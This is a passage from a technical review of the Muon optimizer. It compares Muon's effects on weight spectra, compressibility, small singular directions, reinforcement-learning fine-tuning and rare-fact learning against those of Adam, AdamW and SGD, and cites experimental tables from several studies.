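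The two studies are therefore compatible. Each used a different measure and found higher values under Muon than under Adam or AdamW. For interpretability, this means the bulk of the singular values in Muon's weights can be more even while a few still stand out clearly.

A low stable rank also doesn't guarantee that a matrix has a good low-rank approximation, as Dolatabadi and colleagues inferred from their measurements. The matrix in the middle row has a stable rank of about 11, but keeping only its top 11 singular pairs would discard 87% of the sum of its squared singular values. One would have to test directly whether a model can tolerate such a loss.

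### NuMuon: limiting the rank of each update

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed a variant called NuMuon to make the weights more compressible. Muon limits only the spectral norm of its update, and NuMuon also limits the nuclear norm. Let σᵢ be the momentum's singular values and sᵢ the update's. The best step then maximizes

σ₁s₁ + σ₂s₂ + σ₃s₃ + …

subject to 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ ρ and s₁ + s₂ + … ≤ kρ.

Each unit of the budget kρ lowers the linearized loss most when spent on the largest σᵢ still available. The solution therefore gives the top k directions the full amount ρ and the rest nothing:

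ΔW = −ρ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₖvₖᵀ),

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular directions of the momentum. Setting k to the full rank gives ordinary Muon, and setting it to 1 gives a rank-one step.

Early in training, a small k slows learning. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore started with k at full rank and lowered it to a quarter of full rank, or from 1,024 directions to 256 for a matrix of width 1,024. Finding the top directions takes extra computation, and in a 1.8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model each NuMuon step took 18% longer than a Muon step. Weights trained with NuMuon ended with a lower stable rank than those trained with Muon in every layer and every type of matrix, and smaller values of k lowered it further.

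Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that NuMuon's updates reinforce directions that are already strong in the weights. They measured the distance between the subspace spanned by the top 64 output directions of the weights and the one spanned by those of the update. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared principal angles between the subspaces, so it is 0 if they coincide and about 12.6 if they are perpendicular. It stayed high and nearly constant under Muon but fell gradually under NuMuon. The size of this difference is hard to interpret because the top 64 directions of a Muon update are largely arbitrary.

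### Compression tests

To test whether lower stable rank helps in practice, Dolatabadi and colleagues compressed the trained models with three methods that replace each weight matrix with a product of thinner ones. The table shows results for the Llama 3 model with Dobi-SVD, the strongest of the three. The results are measured in perplexity on the WikiText2 dataset, where perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token.

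| Compression | AdamW | Muon | NuMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 20% | 21.4 | 16.4 | 18.0 |
| 40% | 28.8 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| 60% | 164 | 40.6 | 27.4 |
| 80% | 606 | 113 | 50.1 |

Muon's model is the best of the three up to 20% compression, but it deteriorates quickly after that. Dolatabadi and colleagues call its low-rank structure brittle for this reason. NuMuon starts with a higher perplexity than Muon but has a lower one at 40% compression.

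The AdamW model deteriorates even faster. At 60% compression, its perplexity is almost nine times its original value, compared with 2.6 times for Muon. AdamW also deteriorates more in Qwen3-0.6B, where Muon had the higher stable rank. At 80% compression, perplexity rises from 25.4 to 116 under AdamW and from 19.2 to 50.3 under Muon. Muon's higher stable rank therefore didn't make its weights harder to compress than AdamW's, even though NuMuon's lower stable rank coincided with better compression.

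The ranking also depends on the compression method. With ASVD, an older method, 40% compression raises the Llama 3 model's perplexity to 719 if it was trained with AdamW and 1,444 with Muon, but only to 20.6 with NuMuon. All three compression methods use the model's activations or loss as well as its weights, so the results don't depend on the weight spectrum alone.

One of the comparisons between AdamW and Muon is also unfair. The third method, SVD-LLM, has an optional fine-tuning stage, and Dolatabadi and colleagues reported results without it where it was unstable. For the Llama 3 model trained with Muon, the results with and without fine-tuning are identical at every compression rate. For AdamW, fine-tuning reduces the perplexity at 40% compression from 51.7 to 27.9. AdamW's better average benchmark score in that comparison, 42.1 against Muon's 39.5, is probably due in large part to fine-tuning,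 which Muon's results apparently don't include.

A network can also be easy to compress because it has learned less, so low rank can do more harm than good. When Dolatabadi and colleagues limited every update in Qwen3-0.6B to 5% of full rank, compressing the model by 80% only raised its perplexity from 29.1 to 31.9. But even uncompressed, it was much worse than the model trained with Muon, which had a perplexity of 19.2.

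### Learning rate, weight decay and schedule

The AdamW and Muon runs by Dolatabadi and colleagues differed in more than the optimizer:

| Setting or result | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| Schedule after warmup | Cosine decay | Constant, then decay over the last 20% |
| Weight decay | None listed | 0.1 |
| Final perplexity, Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 19.2 |

The two learning rates aren't directly comparable, because the optimizers take steps of different sizes. The schedules follow the advice of an earlier benchmark, so each optimizer probably ran under conditions that suited it. This is sensible for comparing performance, but it makes the cause of a spectral difference harder to identify.

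The settings also determine how much of the initial random matrix is left at the end. With decoupled weight decay, this can be estimated by summing the learning rate times the decay coefficient over all 8,000 steps. For Muon the total is about 6.2, which leaves e^−6.2, or about 0.2%, of the initial weights. For AdamW, even a decay coefficient of 0.1 would leave 89%, and no decay would leave all of them. Random weights have a fairly high stable rank, so what remains of them may have raised the stable rank of AdamW's matrices and hidden part of Muon's effect. Separately, a constant learning rate keeps adding noise to the bulk of Muon's weights until the rate is lowered at the end of training.

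Wang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by switching off weight decay for both optimizers in the 160-million-parameter models and choosing the learning rates by grid search. Tuning for loss doesn't ensure comparable spectra, though, because very different settings can give almost the same loss. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports such a search for Muon on the One Billion Word dataset. Raising the weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.1 lowered the limit on the singular values from 100,000 to 10, but lowered the validation loss only from 3.992 to 3.980. Learning rates from 0.002 to 0.01 all gave losses between 3.980 and 3.997.

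A transformer's normalization layers multiply each entry of a vector by a learned gain. Researchers can fold these gains into the next weight matrix without changing what the network computes, but *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* notes that folding them in changes the distribution of singular values. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different spectra if only one folds in the gains.

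### Comparisons at equal loss and with SGD

Muon's models had also reached a lower loss by the time their weights were measured. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, Muon's final loss was 0.36 lower than Adam's. For Qwen3-0.6B, the perplexities imply a gap of about 0.28. This extra progress could explain some of the spectral difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since Wang and colleagues found flatter weight spectra under Muon from the start of training. A direct test would compare Adam's final model with an earlier Muon checkpoint at the same loss, although the two would differ in training length and position on the learning-rate schedule.

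An even better comparison would use models that finish at the same loss. Lingle's 1.2-billion-parameter models reached almost identical best losses under Muon and AdamW. Measuring the singular values of their weight matrices would show whether the spectra differ at nearly the same loss.

There is even less evidence about SGD. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with SGD and momentum on a factual-recall task, but reported its accuracy, not its weight spectra. The closest comparison is the linear network that Dragutinović and colleagues studied, where SGD gave the shared matrix a much lower rank than spectral gradient descent did. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* also compares gradient descent with Muon on matrix sensing, the task of reconstructing a matrix from a limited set of measurements. Gradient descent did not reproduce Muon's behaviour even when its steps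 had the same norm, so step size alone can't explain the difference.

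## Whether the small singular directions of an update are signal or noise

Muon gives its largest relative boost to the directions in which the momentum is weakest. In the worked matrix from the first section, it raises 999 directions from 3% of the top direction's size to 100%. This helps if the gradient along those directions reflects something the model still has to learn, such as a rare fact. If the gradient there mostly reflects which examples happened to be in the batch, Muon amplifies noise. The nuclear-rank criterion can't distinguish the two cases.

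Momentum makes noise less of a problem than it is in a single gradient. Suppose a gradient is a fixed rank-one signal plus independent Gaussian noise, scaled so that the noise alone has singular values from 0 to 2. According to random matrix theory, the top singular directions align with the signal only if the signal's singular value exceeds 1. With μ = 0.95, momentum shrinks the noise about sixfold relative to a constant signal, so this threshold falls to 0.16. *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026) describes momentum as a noise filter of this kind and proves that orthogonalizing raw gradients aligns the update less well with the signal. Part of the proof covers only a rank-one signal in Gaussian noise. Real gradients are more complicated, so researchers have tested the small directions directly.

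### Orthogonalizing only the directions above or below a threshold

In Spectrally Targeted Muon, Goyal and Ramkumar orthogonalize part of the momentum M and leave the rest at its raw size. They choose a threshold τ and compute MᵀM − τ²I. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the momentum's input directions, and its eigenvalues are σ² − τ², which are positive for singular values above τ and negative for those below. The Newton–Schulz iteration turns these eigenvalues into +1 and −1. If S is the result, the matrices

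P_top = (I + S)/2 and P_bottom = (I − S)/2

project onto the directions above and below the threshold. With O as the fully orthogonalized momentum, the two possible updates are

O P_top + M P_bottom, which raises only the top directions, and

M P_top + O P_bottom, which raises only the bottom ones.

Goyal and Ramkumar trained a 12-layer transformer of width 768 on 0.8 billion tokens. The momentum's singular values were all far below 1, so the directions left at their raw size took much smaller steps than the others. The table gives the final validation losses.

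| Threshold τ | Only directions above τ raised | Only directions below τ raised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 3.875 | 3.309 |
| 0.001 | 3.714 | 3.409 |
| 0.0004 | 3.573 | 3.633 |
| 0.0002 | 3.486 | 3.739 |
| 0.0001 | 3.425 | 3.772 |

Muon reached a loss of 3.280, AdamW with warmup 3.396, and momentum SGD with each update divided by its spectral norm 3.591. Raising all but the few largest directions came within 0.03 of Muon's loss, although the raised directions accounted for only about 13% of the momentum's squared Frobenius norm. Raising only the top 1% of directions was worse than raising none, and a learning rate about ten times higher increased that version's loss to 4.800.

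The comparison exaggerates the weakness of the top directions, because the threshold τ is the same for every matrix. At the higher thresholds, all the singular values in most of the deeper layers were below τ, so the top-only versions hardly trained those layers. The bottom-only versions had a similar problem at low thresholds. They barely trained the MLP output matrices, and some runs had loss spikes.

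The result seemed to be the opposite in a small image classifier. Orthogonalizing only the singular values above 1 matched Muon's accuracy, while orthogonalizing only the smaller ones did about as badly as SGD. The important singular values were mostly above 1, so orthogonalization shrank them. But whether Muon amplifies small directions or shrinks large ones depends on the scale of the loss, which doesn't affect Muon's steps. In both experiments, the versions that did badly were those in which a few top directions dominated the update.

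### Flat weights without a lower loss

The same runs show that flat weights and a low loss don't always go together. Goyal and Ramkumar measured the share ρ of each update that rotates the weights' singular directions without changing their singular values. Since ρ is always close to 1, they report −log(1 − ρ). If the share is measured by squared Frobenius norm, a random 768 × 768 update would score about 6.6.

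Every optimizer scored below a random update, so each put a larger share of its steps into changing singular values than a random update would. The scores rose during training, fastest while the learning rate was falling. The bottom-only versions rotated the weights more than Muon did, and the top-only versions rotated them less. Under AdamW and the top-only versions, the part of the update that changed singular values was concentrated on the weights' leading directions. Reducing the top directions' share of the update therefore kept the weights' spectrum flatter.

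This flatness did not determine the loss. The bottom-only versions kept the weights' effective rank about as high as Muon did, but had higher losses than Muon. AdamW's weights lost much of their effective rank, yet AdamW with warmup beat every partial version except the one that reached a loss of 3.309. Flat weights therefore seem to be mostly a by-product of updates that the top directions don't dominate.

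### How many directions Muon needs

To remove the small singular directions from the update, Magakyan and colleagues computed an SVD of the momentum, set the singular values of the top directions to 1 and discarded the other directions. Unlike a fixed threshold, this keeps the same fraction of directions in every matrix, so every matrix continues to train. They tested this on models with 77, 160 and 354 million parameters, each trained on a compute-optimal number of tokens.

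| Directions kept | Result compared with full Muon |
|---|---|
| Top 90% | Almost identical |
| Top 50% | Slightly worse |
| Top 25% | About 10–20% less token-efficient |
| Top 10% | About 50% less token-efficient |

The loss curves ran parallel after the first few hundred steps, so full Muon's advantage might have come only from a better start. To check, Magakyan and colleagues trained with full Muon for 125 or 250 steps and then switched to the top 10% of singular directions. A large gap still opened, so the other directions matter later in training too.

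Both experiments suggest that many of the useful directions lie between the top few and the middle of the spectrum. Dropping the bottom half hurts training only slightly, but this doesn't prove that those directions are noise. A dropped direction stays in the momentum and can enter the top half later, once the model has learned from the stronger directions.

Whether the small directions are signal or noise could matter for very large models, in which Newton–Schulz may no longer bring the singular values of half of the directions close to 1. Magakyan and colleagues found that the normalized momentum's singular values shrink as models grow, fitted power laws to them, and extrapolated from 2.8 billion parameters to 300 billion. The median would fall to 0.0014 in a query matrix about three-quarters of the way through the network and to 0.00005 in the last attention output matrix. The five-step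 polynomials used in the NanoGPT speedrun would raise these medians to about 0.64 and 0.025, so half of the directions in the last matrix would barely train. DeepSeek-V4's ten steps would bring both medians close to 1.

### Probing each direction on held-out data

A direction that contains only noise from one batch shouldn't lower the loss on another. Wu and colleagues used this idea to test individual directions. They took checkpoints of a 64-million-parameter model trained with Muon and computed the SVD of each momentum matrix. For each rank d that they tested, they moved all 72 weight matrices a small distance along their d-th singular pair and measured the slope and curvature of the loss on a different batch. If the loss is roughly quadratic, then

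best step = slope / curvature

fall in loss = slope² / (2 × curvature),

where the slope is the rate at which the loss initially falls.

The best step size for the top direction was close to the learning rate in use, while most other directions could take steps several times larger. The best step size grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the rank until about rank 32 of 512, then levelled off. This pattern developed during training, with the second direction's best step size growing from about twice the top direction's at training step 50 to about five times within a few hundred training steps. The profile had a similar shape in a larger model and in one trained with AdamW.

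Only 0.5% of the probes failed the check for a falling loss and positive curvature, which is good evidence that the small directions contain signal. Wu and colleagues had to measure the loss on a different batch from the one that produced the gradient, because the small directions looked much better on the original batch. Still, each probe combined 72 matrices, so useful directions in some could hide noise in others. The best step along a direction can also be large but barely lower the loss, if the slope is tiny and the curvature is even smaller.

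To test whether the profile helps training, Wu and colleagues designed Spectral-Aware Muon (SAMuon), which leaves the top direction at Muon's scale and makes the bulk several times larger, with a gradual transition over the leading directions. In models of 124 million to 1 billion parameters, SAMuon reached Muon's final loss with 13.3–24.0% fewer tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter model with the smaller batch, the final losses were 2.760 for AdamW, 2.725 for Muon and 2.711 for SAMuon. A simpler version that scales down only the top direction relative to the rest used 13.3–22.1% fewer tokens than Muon and added 0.5% to the time per step.

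The savings generally grew with batch size, from 20.3% to 24.0% in the smallest model and from 13.3% to 15.6% in the largest. This would make sense if larger batches reduce the noise in the small directions. The savings were smaller in larger models, but those models also trained on fewer tokens per parameter and reused settings tuned on the smallest one. Each configuration had only one run.

### When the isotropic curvature model favours equal singular values

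Weijie Su (2025), in *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization*, worked out which singular values an update should have if no direction is special. (This is not the Su who wrote about QK-Clip.) If the weights change by −Q, the model chooses Q to minimize

−⟨G, Q⟩ + average of H(‖Qx‖₂) over all inputs x of length one.

The first term is the predicted decrease in loss. The second is a penalty that depends only on how far the step moves the layer's output.

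The best update always keeps the gradient's singular directions, but the update's singular values depend on how fast H grows. If H is quadratic, the best update is proportional to the gradient, as in SGD. If H grows faster, the best singular values are closer together than the gradient's but stay in the same order. They are all equal only if the slope of H jumps at some radius. For example, if H is close to zero up to that radius and very large beyond it, the best step goes exactly that far in every direction.

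For H = cr⁴, each singular value s of the update solves

s³ + Ds = kσ,

where σ is the gradient's singular value, D is half the sum of all the s², and k is a constant. If the gradient is the worked matrix, the ratio of its largest singular value to the others falls from 33 to 21, compared with 1 under Muon. Su measured H in GPT-2 and found that beyond a certain distance it typically grew roughly as r^2.2, which would even out the singular values less than r⁴ does. The model therefore favours an update much closer to SGD's than to Muon's, and can't explain why Muon does so much better than SGD. The likely reason is that curvature does depend on direction, as Wu and colleagues found in their probes.

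Their results also contradict the prediction about order, because the best steps are larger for small directions than for the top one. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of this with an optimizer called Freon, which replaces each singular value σ with σ^(1 − 2c). Setting c = ½ gives Muon, and larger values of c give smaller directions larger steps. In their GPT-2 experiments, c = ⅔ did about as well as Muon or slightly better. At c = ⅔, the worked matrix's small directions would take steps 3.2 times as large as the top one's. Shumaylov and colleagues proved that steepest descent can't give smaller directions larger steps under the spectral norm or any other norm that depends only on singular values.

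The optimizer Kaon replaces the singular values with effectively random numbers, yet it closely matched Muon's performance. The random factors probably average out over many updates, so each direction gets a similar total step. Setting the largest 5% of singular values to zero and leaving the rest unchanged improved on SGD but fell short of Muon. So the singular values don't have to be exactly equal, but removing the largest ones isn't enough to match Muon if the rest are still very uneven.

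### Partial orthogonalization in a much longer run

Qi and colleagues tested milder flattening with their family of optimizers, which raise the singular values to a power p. They applied this to the momentum and also to Adam's update. They tuned the learning rate for each version on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 without weight decay. The best validation losses, from Qi and colleagues, were:

| Power p | Applied to momentum | Applied to Adam's update |
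|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.092 (SGD with momentum) | 2.871 (Adam) |
| ½ | 2.895 | 2.870 |
| ¼ | 2.876 | 2.872 |
| 0 | 2.887 (Muon) | 2.879 |

Flattening the singular values of the raw momentum helped a lot, but raising them to the power p = ¼ worked slightly better than full orthogonalization (p = 0). Adam's loss was 0.016 lower than Muon's, and flattening Adam's update brought no real gain. Muon was the least sensitive to the learning rate of the momentum versions. Its loss varied by only 0.004 as the learning rate rose from 0.003 to 0.01, whereas training with p = ½ diverged at 1.5 times the best learning rate.

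These results appear to conflict with those of Goyal and Ramkumar, where Muon clearly outperformed AdamW. Training length may explain much of the difference. Qi and colleagues trained on about 98 billion tokens, or nearly 800 per parameter, compared with 0.8 billion tokens in the other study. They argue that late in training the small directions contain mostly noise, which Muon amplifies. They didn't measure the noise, and training without weight decay may also have hurt Muon.

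*Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (Xie, 2026) gives this argument a theoretical basis. When Gaussian noise dominates the gradient, Muon's average update is proportional to the true gradient. Muon then no longer evens out the signal's singular values, and SGD with a suitable learning rate would make the same average progress. Muon also adds noise that momentum reduces but can't remove, so the loss settles at a higher level. Xie therefore suggests switching to SGD with momentum once noise dominates. This fits the earlier finding by Shen and colleagues that switching from Muon to AdamW near the end of a run lowered the final loss.

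### Failures in reinforcement learning and robotics

Muon's clearest failure so far is in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. In *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using two algorithms and two datasets, for eight settings in all. AdamW improved accuracy, but Muon reduced it to near zero, often below the model's starting accuracy.

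Fan and colleagues attribute this to noise. They measured a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared norm of the average gradient divided by the gradient's variance. With AdamW, this ratio was much lower in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of problem. Reinforcement learning gives a single reward for a whole answer, rather than a target for every token as in supervised fine-tuning.

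Their remedy is called Pion (unrelated to the optimizer of the same name that keeps the weights' singular values fixed). It changes the Newton–Schulz polynomials so that large singular values go to 1 and small ones to 0. It first applies 1.875x − 1.25x³ + 0.375x⁵ and then 2.5x³ − 1.5x⁵, for five steps in total. With two steps of the first polynomial and three of the second, a normalized singular value of 0.3 ends at about 0.85 and one of 0.2 at about 0.03. The squared singular values add up to 1 after normalization, so at most 25 directions can reach 0.2. Pion therefore keeps only a few leading directions, almost the reverse of what worked in pretraining. It also treats each attention head separately in reinforcement learning. It learned faster than AdamW in all eight settings.

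This supports the noise explanation but doesn't prove it. Pion's updates have far fewer directions than Muon's and therefore a smaller Frobenius norm, so smaller steps could explain part of the improvement. Fan and colleagues also tried the reverse filter, which shrinks the large singular values and raises the small ones. With this filter, the model's accuracy stayed at its starting level. If amplified noise alone made the model collapse under Muon, we would expect the reverse filter to do similar damage, unless it also took smaller steps.

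Fan and colleagues trained models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and the problem was limited to the part that produces the movements. This part outputs only seven numbers at a time, and its gradients had a lower effective rank than those of the vision and language parts. When they used Muon for this part alone and AdamW for the rest, the robot succeeded less often than with AdamW throughout. But using Muon for nearly all the matrices raised the success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 79% to 94%, and using Pion instead for the movement part raised it to 96%. On a physical robot, the average success rates were 31% with AdamW, 39% with Muon and 86% with the combination of Muon and Pion.

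Differences between pretraining and fine-tuning could explain these results. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the model has a lot to learn, and every token in a large batch provides a target. Many weak directions can therefore contain useful signal. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works and usually needs only small changes. Muon's step stays the same size however weak the gradient is, so it can overwrite existing abilities along directions where the new data provide little signal. Lowering the learning rate would reduce this damage, but it would slow learning along the useful directions by the same factor. Applying the held-out test of Wu and colleagues to reinforcement learning would show whether the small directions of its updates contain any usable signal.

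## Learning of rare facts and features under Muon and Adam

A fact that rarely appears in the training data contributes little to the average gradient, so SGD learns it slowly. Muon makes the update equally strong in every singular direction, so it could learn rare facts sooner. Wang and colleagues argue that this is a major reason Muon outperforms Adam in language models. Their argument starts from a simple model of how a weight matrix stores facts.

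### Storing facts as a sum of outer products

A linear associative memory is a matrix that maps a vector for each question to a vector for its answer. Let s₁ represent "the capital of France" and o₁ "Paris", and let s₂ represent "the capital of Italy" and o₂ "Rome". The matrix that stores these facts is

W = o₁s₁ᵀ + o₂s₂ᵀ + …

If the question vectors are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of length one, then Ws₁ = o₁ and Ws₂ = o₂, so the matrix maps each question vector to its correct answer vector. If the answer vectors are orthonormal too, this sum is an SVD of W, and each fact has a singular value of 1.

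Suppose the French question makes up 99 of every 100 training examples and the Italian question makes up the other one. Let s₁ = o₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = o₂ = (0, 1). With a squared loss and weights that start at zero, the first step of gradient descent is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 0.99 and 0.01. SGD therefore learns the common fact 99 times faster than the rare one. Muon replaces both singular values with 1 and learns the two facts equally fast. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, gives the same update for this diagonal gradient.

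Sign descent loses this advantage if we rotate both facts by 45 degrees, as in the two-by-two example in the first section. The facts are still perpendicular, but they now share coordinates, and taking signs removes the weaker direction, which is the rare fact. Sign descent doesn't start learning the rare fact until the common one is about 99% learned, when the signs of the off-diagonal entries change. Muon's update is the same as before the rotation.

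Learning the two facts equally makes them harder to read from the weights. Muon's W is a multiple of the identity matrix throughout this example, so an SVD can't separate the two facts. Partway through training with SGD, the singular values differ and the singular directions are exactly the two facts.

### A theorem about the worst-learned fact

Wang and colleagues proved a similar contrast when the number of facts, K, is large. In their model, a softmax turns the scores of all K answers into probabilities, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss. The theorem assumes that the question vectors and the answer vectors each form an orthonormal set, and that the facts fall into two groups of equally frequent facts. The weights start at zero, and none of the optimizers uses momentum.

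Each optimizer takes one step, just large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability of 1 − ε. The theorem then bounds the probability of the correct answer for the worst-learned fact:

| Optimizer | Probability for the worst-learned fact |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | At most of order ε^(−r) K^(r−1), where r is the lowest frequency divided by the highest |
| Muon | At least 1 − ε(1 + O(log K / K)) |
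| Sign descent, most favourable vectors | At least 1 − ε |
| Sign descent, an unfavourable example | At most of order ε^(−0.7) K^(−0.3) |

For example, if 200 of 1,000 facts account for 80% of the training data, each common fact is 16 times as frequent as each rare one. When gradient descent brings the common facts to a probability of 90%, the rare ones are at 0.18%, barely above the 0.1% expected by chance. Muon brings both groups to about 90%. A second theorem extends this result to many steps.

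The result for sign descent is less directly about rarity, because in the unfavourable example the vectors determine which facts fall behind, and the exponents 0.7 and 0.3 don't depend on the frequencies. The theorem shows that sign descent can learn facts unevenly, but not that rare facts always fall behind.

In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions for any number of frequency groups, again assuming orthonormal vectors. Under gradient descent, the loss on a fact with frequency p is about 1/(pt) after t steps, so a fact that is 99 times rarer needs 99 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Under Muon, the loss falls exponentially at nearly the same rate for every fact. They also tested gradient descent with each step divided by its Frobenius norm. This was faster than ordinary gradient descent but learned the facts less evenly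 than Muon, so the size of Muon's steps doesn't fully explain its advantage.

Sign descent can match Muon if we first rotate the coordinates so that each fact has its own axis. Li and colleagues proved this but point out that those coordinates aren't available to a practical optimizer. In their simulation with 100 facts, ordinary sign descent failed to learn the rare ones.

### Which transformer matrices benefit

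Wang and colleagues trained some matrices of a 160-million-parameter NanoGPT with Muon and the rest with Adam to find out where Muon helps in a language model. The table shows validation losses after 10,000 steps for the version with an ordinary MLP.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
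| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| MLP input | 3.717 | 58% |
| Value, output and MLP output | 3.605 | 89% |
| Value, output and both MLP matrices | 3.586 | 94% |
| All of these | 3.565 | 100% |

Query and key matrices determine which tokens attend to each other, while value and output matrices determine what information attention passes on. Wang and colleagues treat the value, output and MLP matrices as the model's associative memory, partly because earlier studies had edited a model's facts by changing its MLP weights. The results in the table fit this interpretation.

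The number of parameters doesn't explain the pattern. The query and key matrices have as many parameters as the value and output matrices, but using Muon for them gave only a fifth of the improvement. Using Muon for the MLP input matrices in every other layer, which match the query and key matrices in total size, lowered the loss by 0.078, compared with 0.032 for the query and key matrices. Exploding attention scores can't explain the pattern either, because the model normalized its queries and keys and no layer's largest score exceeded 8.4. The pattern also appeared in a model with a gated MLP and in one with 0.7 billion parameters.

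The ablation shows which matrices benefit from Muon, but not whether they benefit because they store facts. The nuclear-rank criterion doesn't explain why the query and key matrices gain so little, since their gradients usually had a high nuclear rank too. Adam may already do well on those matrices.

### Biographies of common and rare people

A more direct test used questions about invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Wang and colleagues report over 200,000 people in their main text but 32,768 in their description of the dataset. The number of training questions per person followed a power law, from 196,608 for the most common person to six for each of the 16,384 rarest. Accuracy is how often the model gets the first token of the answer right.

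| Questions per person | Training steps | Muon | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,000 | 85% | 31% | 16% |
| 96 | 5,000 | 100% | 94% | 31% |
| 96 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| 24 | 2,000 | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| 24 | 5,000 | 96% | 30% | 15% |
| 24 | 10,000 | 100% | 89% | 29% |
| 6 | 2,000 | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| 6 | 5,000 | 32% | 11% | 8% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 98% | 26% | 13% |

Using Muon for only the value, output and MLP matrices still gave 95% on the rarest people. Using it for only the query and key matrices gave 29%, hardly better than Adam.

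Muon learned common facts faster than rare ones, whereas the orthonormal model predicts that it learns all facts at the same rate. After 5,000 steps, the network trained with Muon correctly answered nearly every question about people with 96 questions each, but only a third of those about people with six. Muon's results at 5,000 steps resemble Adam's at 10,000, so much of its lead could come from learning everything about twice as fast. The runs ended at 10,000 steps, so they don't show whether Adam would have caught up.

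Two further results suggest that general speed isn't the whole explanation. With a gated MLP, Muon reached 51% on the rarest people after 5,000 steps, while Adam reached only 24% after 10,000. More importantly, the gap between the optimizers shrank when the frequencies were less uneven and almost disappeared when everyone appeared equally often. A general twofold speedup should still have been visible there. Token frequencies remained very uneven in the equal-frequency dataset, so the imbalance between facts seems to matter more than the imbalance between tokens.

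Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary text. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Muon's advantage over Adam in training loss grew steadily from the most common tokens to the rarest. Training loss doesn't measure how well the models predict rare tokens in new text.

Muon doesn't help with every kind of rarity. In another experiment, a model had to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt, a task that relies mainly on the query and key matrices. Some groups of rules were much rarer than others in training. Both optimizers learned the common rules and made little progress on the rare ones.

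There is also some evidence from image classification. When Li and colleagues removed part of the MNIST training data to make some digits rarer, Muon classified the rare digits more accurately than AdamW did and the common digits about as accurately. They used a learning rate of 0.005 for every optimizer, though, so better tuning might have helped AdamW.

### When facts outnumber dimensions

A d × d matrix can store at most d facts if their vectors are orthonormal, but language models store far more. This is possible if different facts use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Each singular direction of the gradient is then a mixture of facts, so making the singular values equal no longer gives each fact equal weight in the update.

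An example with three facts in two dimensions shows this. Suppose that each fact uses one vector for both its question and its answer, that the three vectors are at angles of 0, 90 and 45 degrees, and that the facts make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, respectively. With squared loss, the first gradient has only two singular directions, and neither matches a fact's vector. The top direction is 9 degrees from the most common fact's vector, toward the rarest fact's vector.

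Wang and colleagues defend the orthonormal assumption with measurements from Llama 3 8B. The average angle between the activation vectors for 3,000 facts was close to 90 degrees in every layer they tested. This is weak evidence, because even two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular. Many more than 4,096 facts could share the space with only small overlaps, but those overlaps can still add up to substantial interference.

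Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, analysed this case with random Gaussian vectors and many more facts than dimensions. The i-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α greater than 1. A fact counts as stored if its correct answer has the highest score. For batches of B examples, one step stores roughly this many of the most common facts:

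SGD: the smaller of d^(1/(2α)) and B^(1/α)

Muon: the smaller of d^(1 + 1/(2α)) and B^(1/α)

These formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000 and α = 1.5, they give:

| Examples per batch | Facts stored by SGD | Facts stored by Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

With a large enough batch, one Muon step stores 1,000 times as many facts as one SGD step, and ten times as many facts as the matrix has dimensions. Muon has no advantage when the batch is small, because most of the rare facts don't appear in it.

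The limits come from interference between facts. Under SGD, a fact raises the score of its own answer in proportion to its frequency, while the most common facts add interference of about 1/√d, or 0.03, to every score. With α = 1.5, only the ten most common facts exceed that level. Muon gives the first 1,000 or so facts scores of similar size. Beyond that, the score falls roughly as (d/i)^α, so the 4,000th fact has a score about an eighth as large and the 10,000th cannot be distinguished from the interference. Muon therefore still favours more frequent facts among the rare ones. This could explain why the model trained with Muon learned the biographies in order of frequency, since they contain far more facts than any of its matrices has dimensions.

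Muon's advantage in this theory comes early in training. For α = 1.5, SGD needs four steps to store as many facts as Muon stores in one, and afterwards it stays only three steps behind. This result is partly heuristic because it assumes that facts contribute nothing to the gradient once the model has learned them. SGD also needs a steeply rising learning rate, while Muon can use a constant one.

Kim and colleagues tested the one-step formulas in simulations with 100,000 facts, and the results matched closely. They also compared Muon with Newton's method, which uses the full curvature of the loss. One step of each stores about the same number of facts when the vectors are spread evenly over all directions, but Muon stores fewer when the answer vectors favour some directions. The theory doesn't cover Adam, so it supports Muon's advantage over SGD on overlapping facts more than its advantage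 over Adam.

### Rare facts and wrong labels

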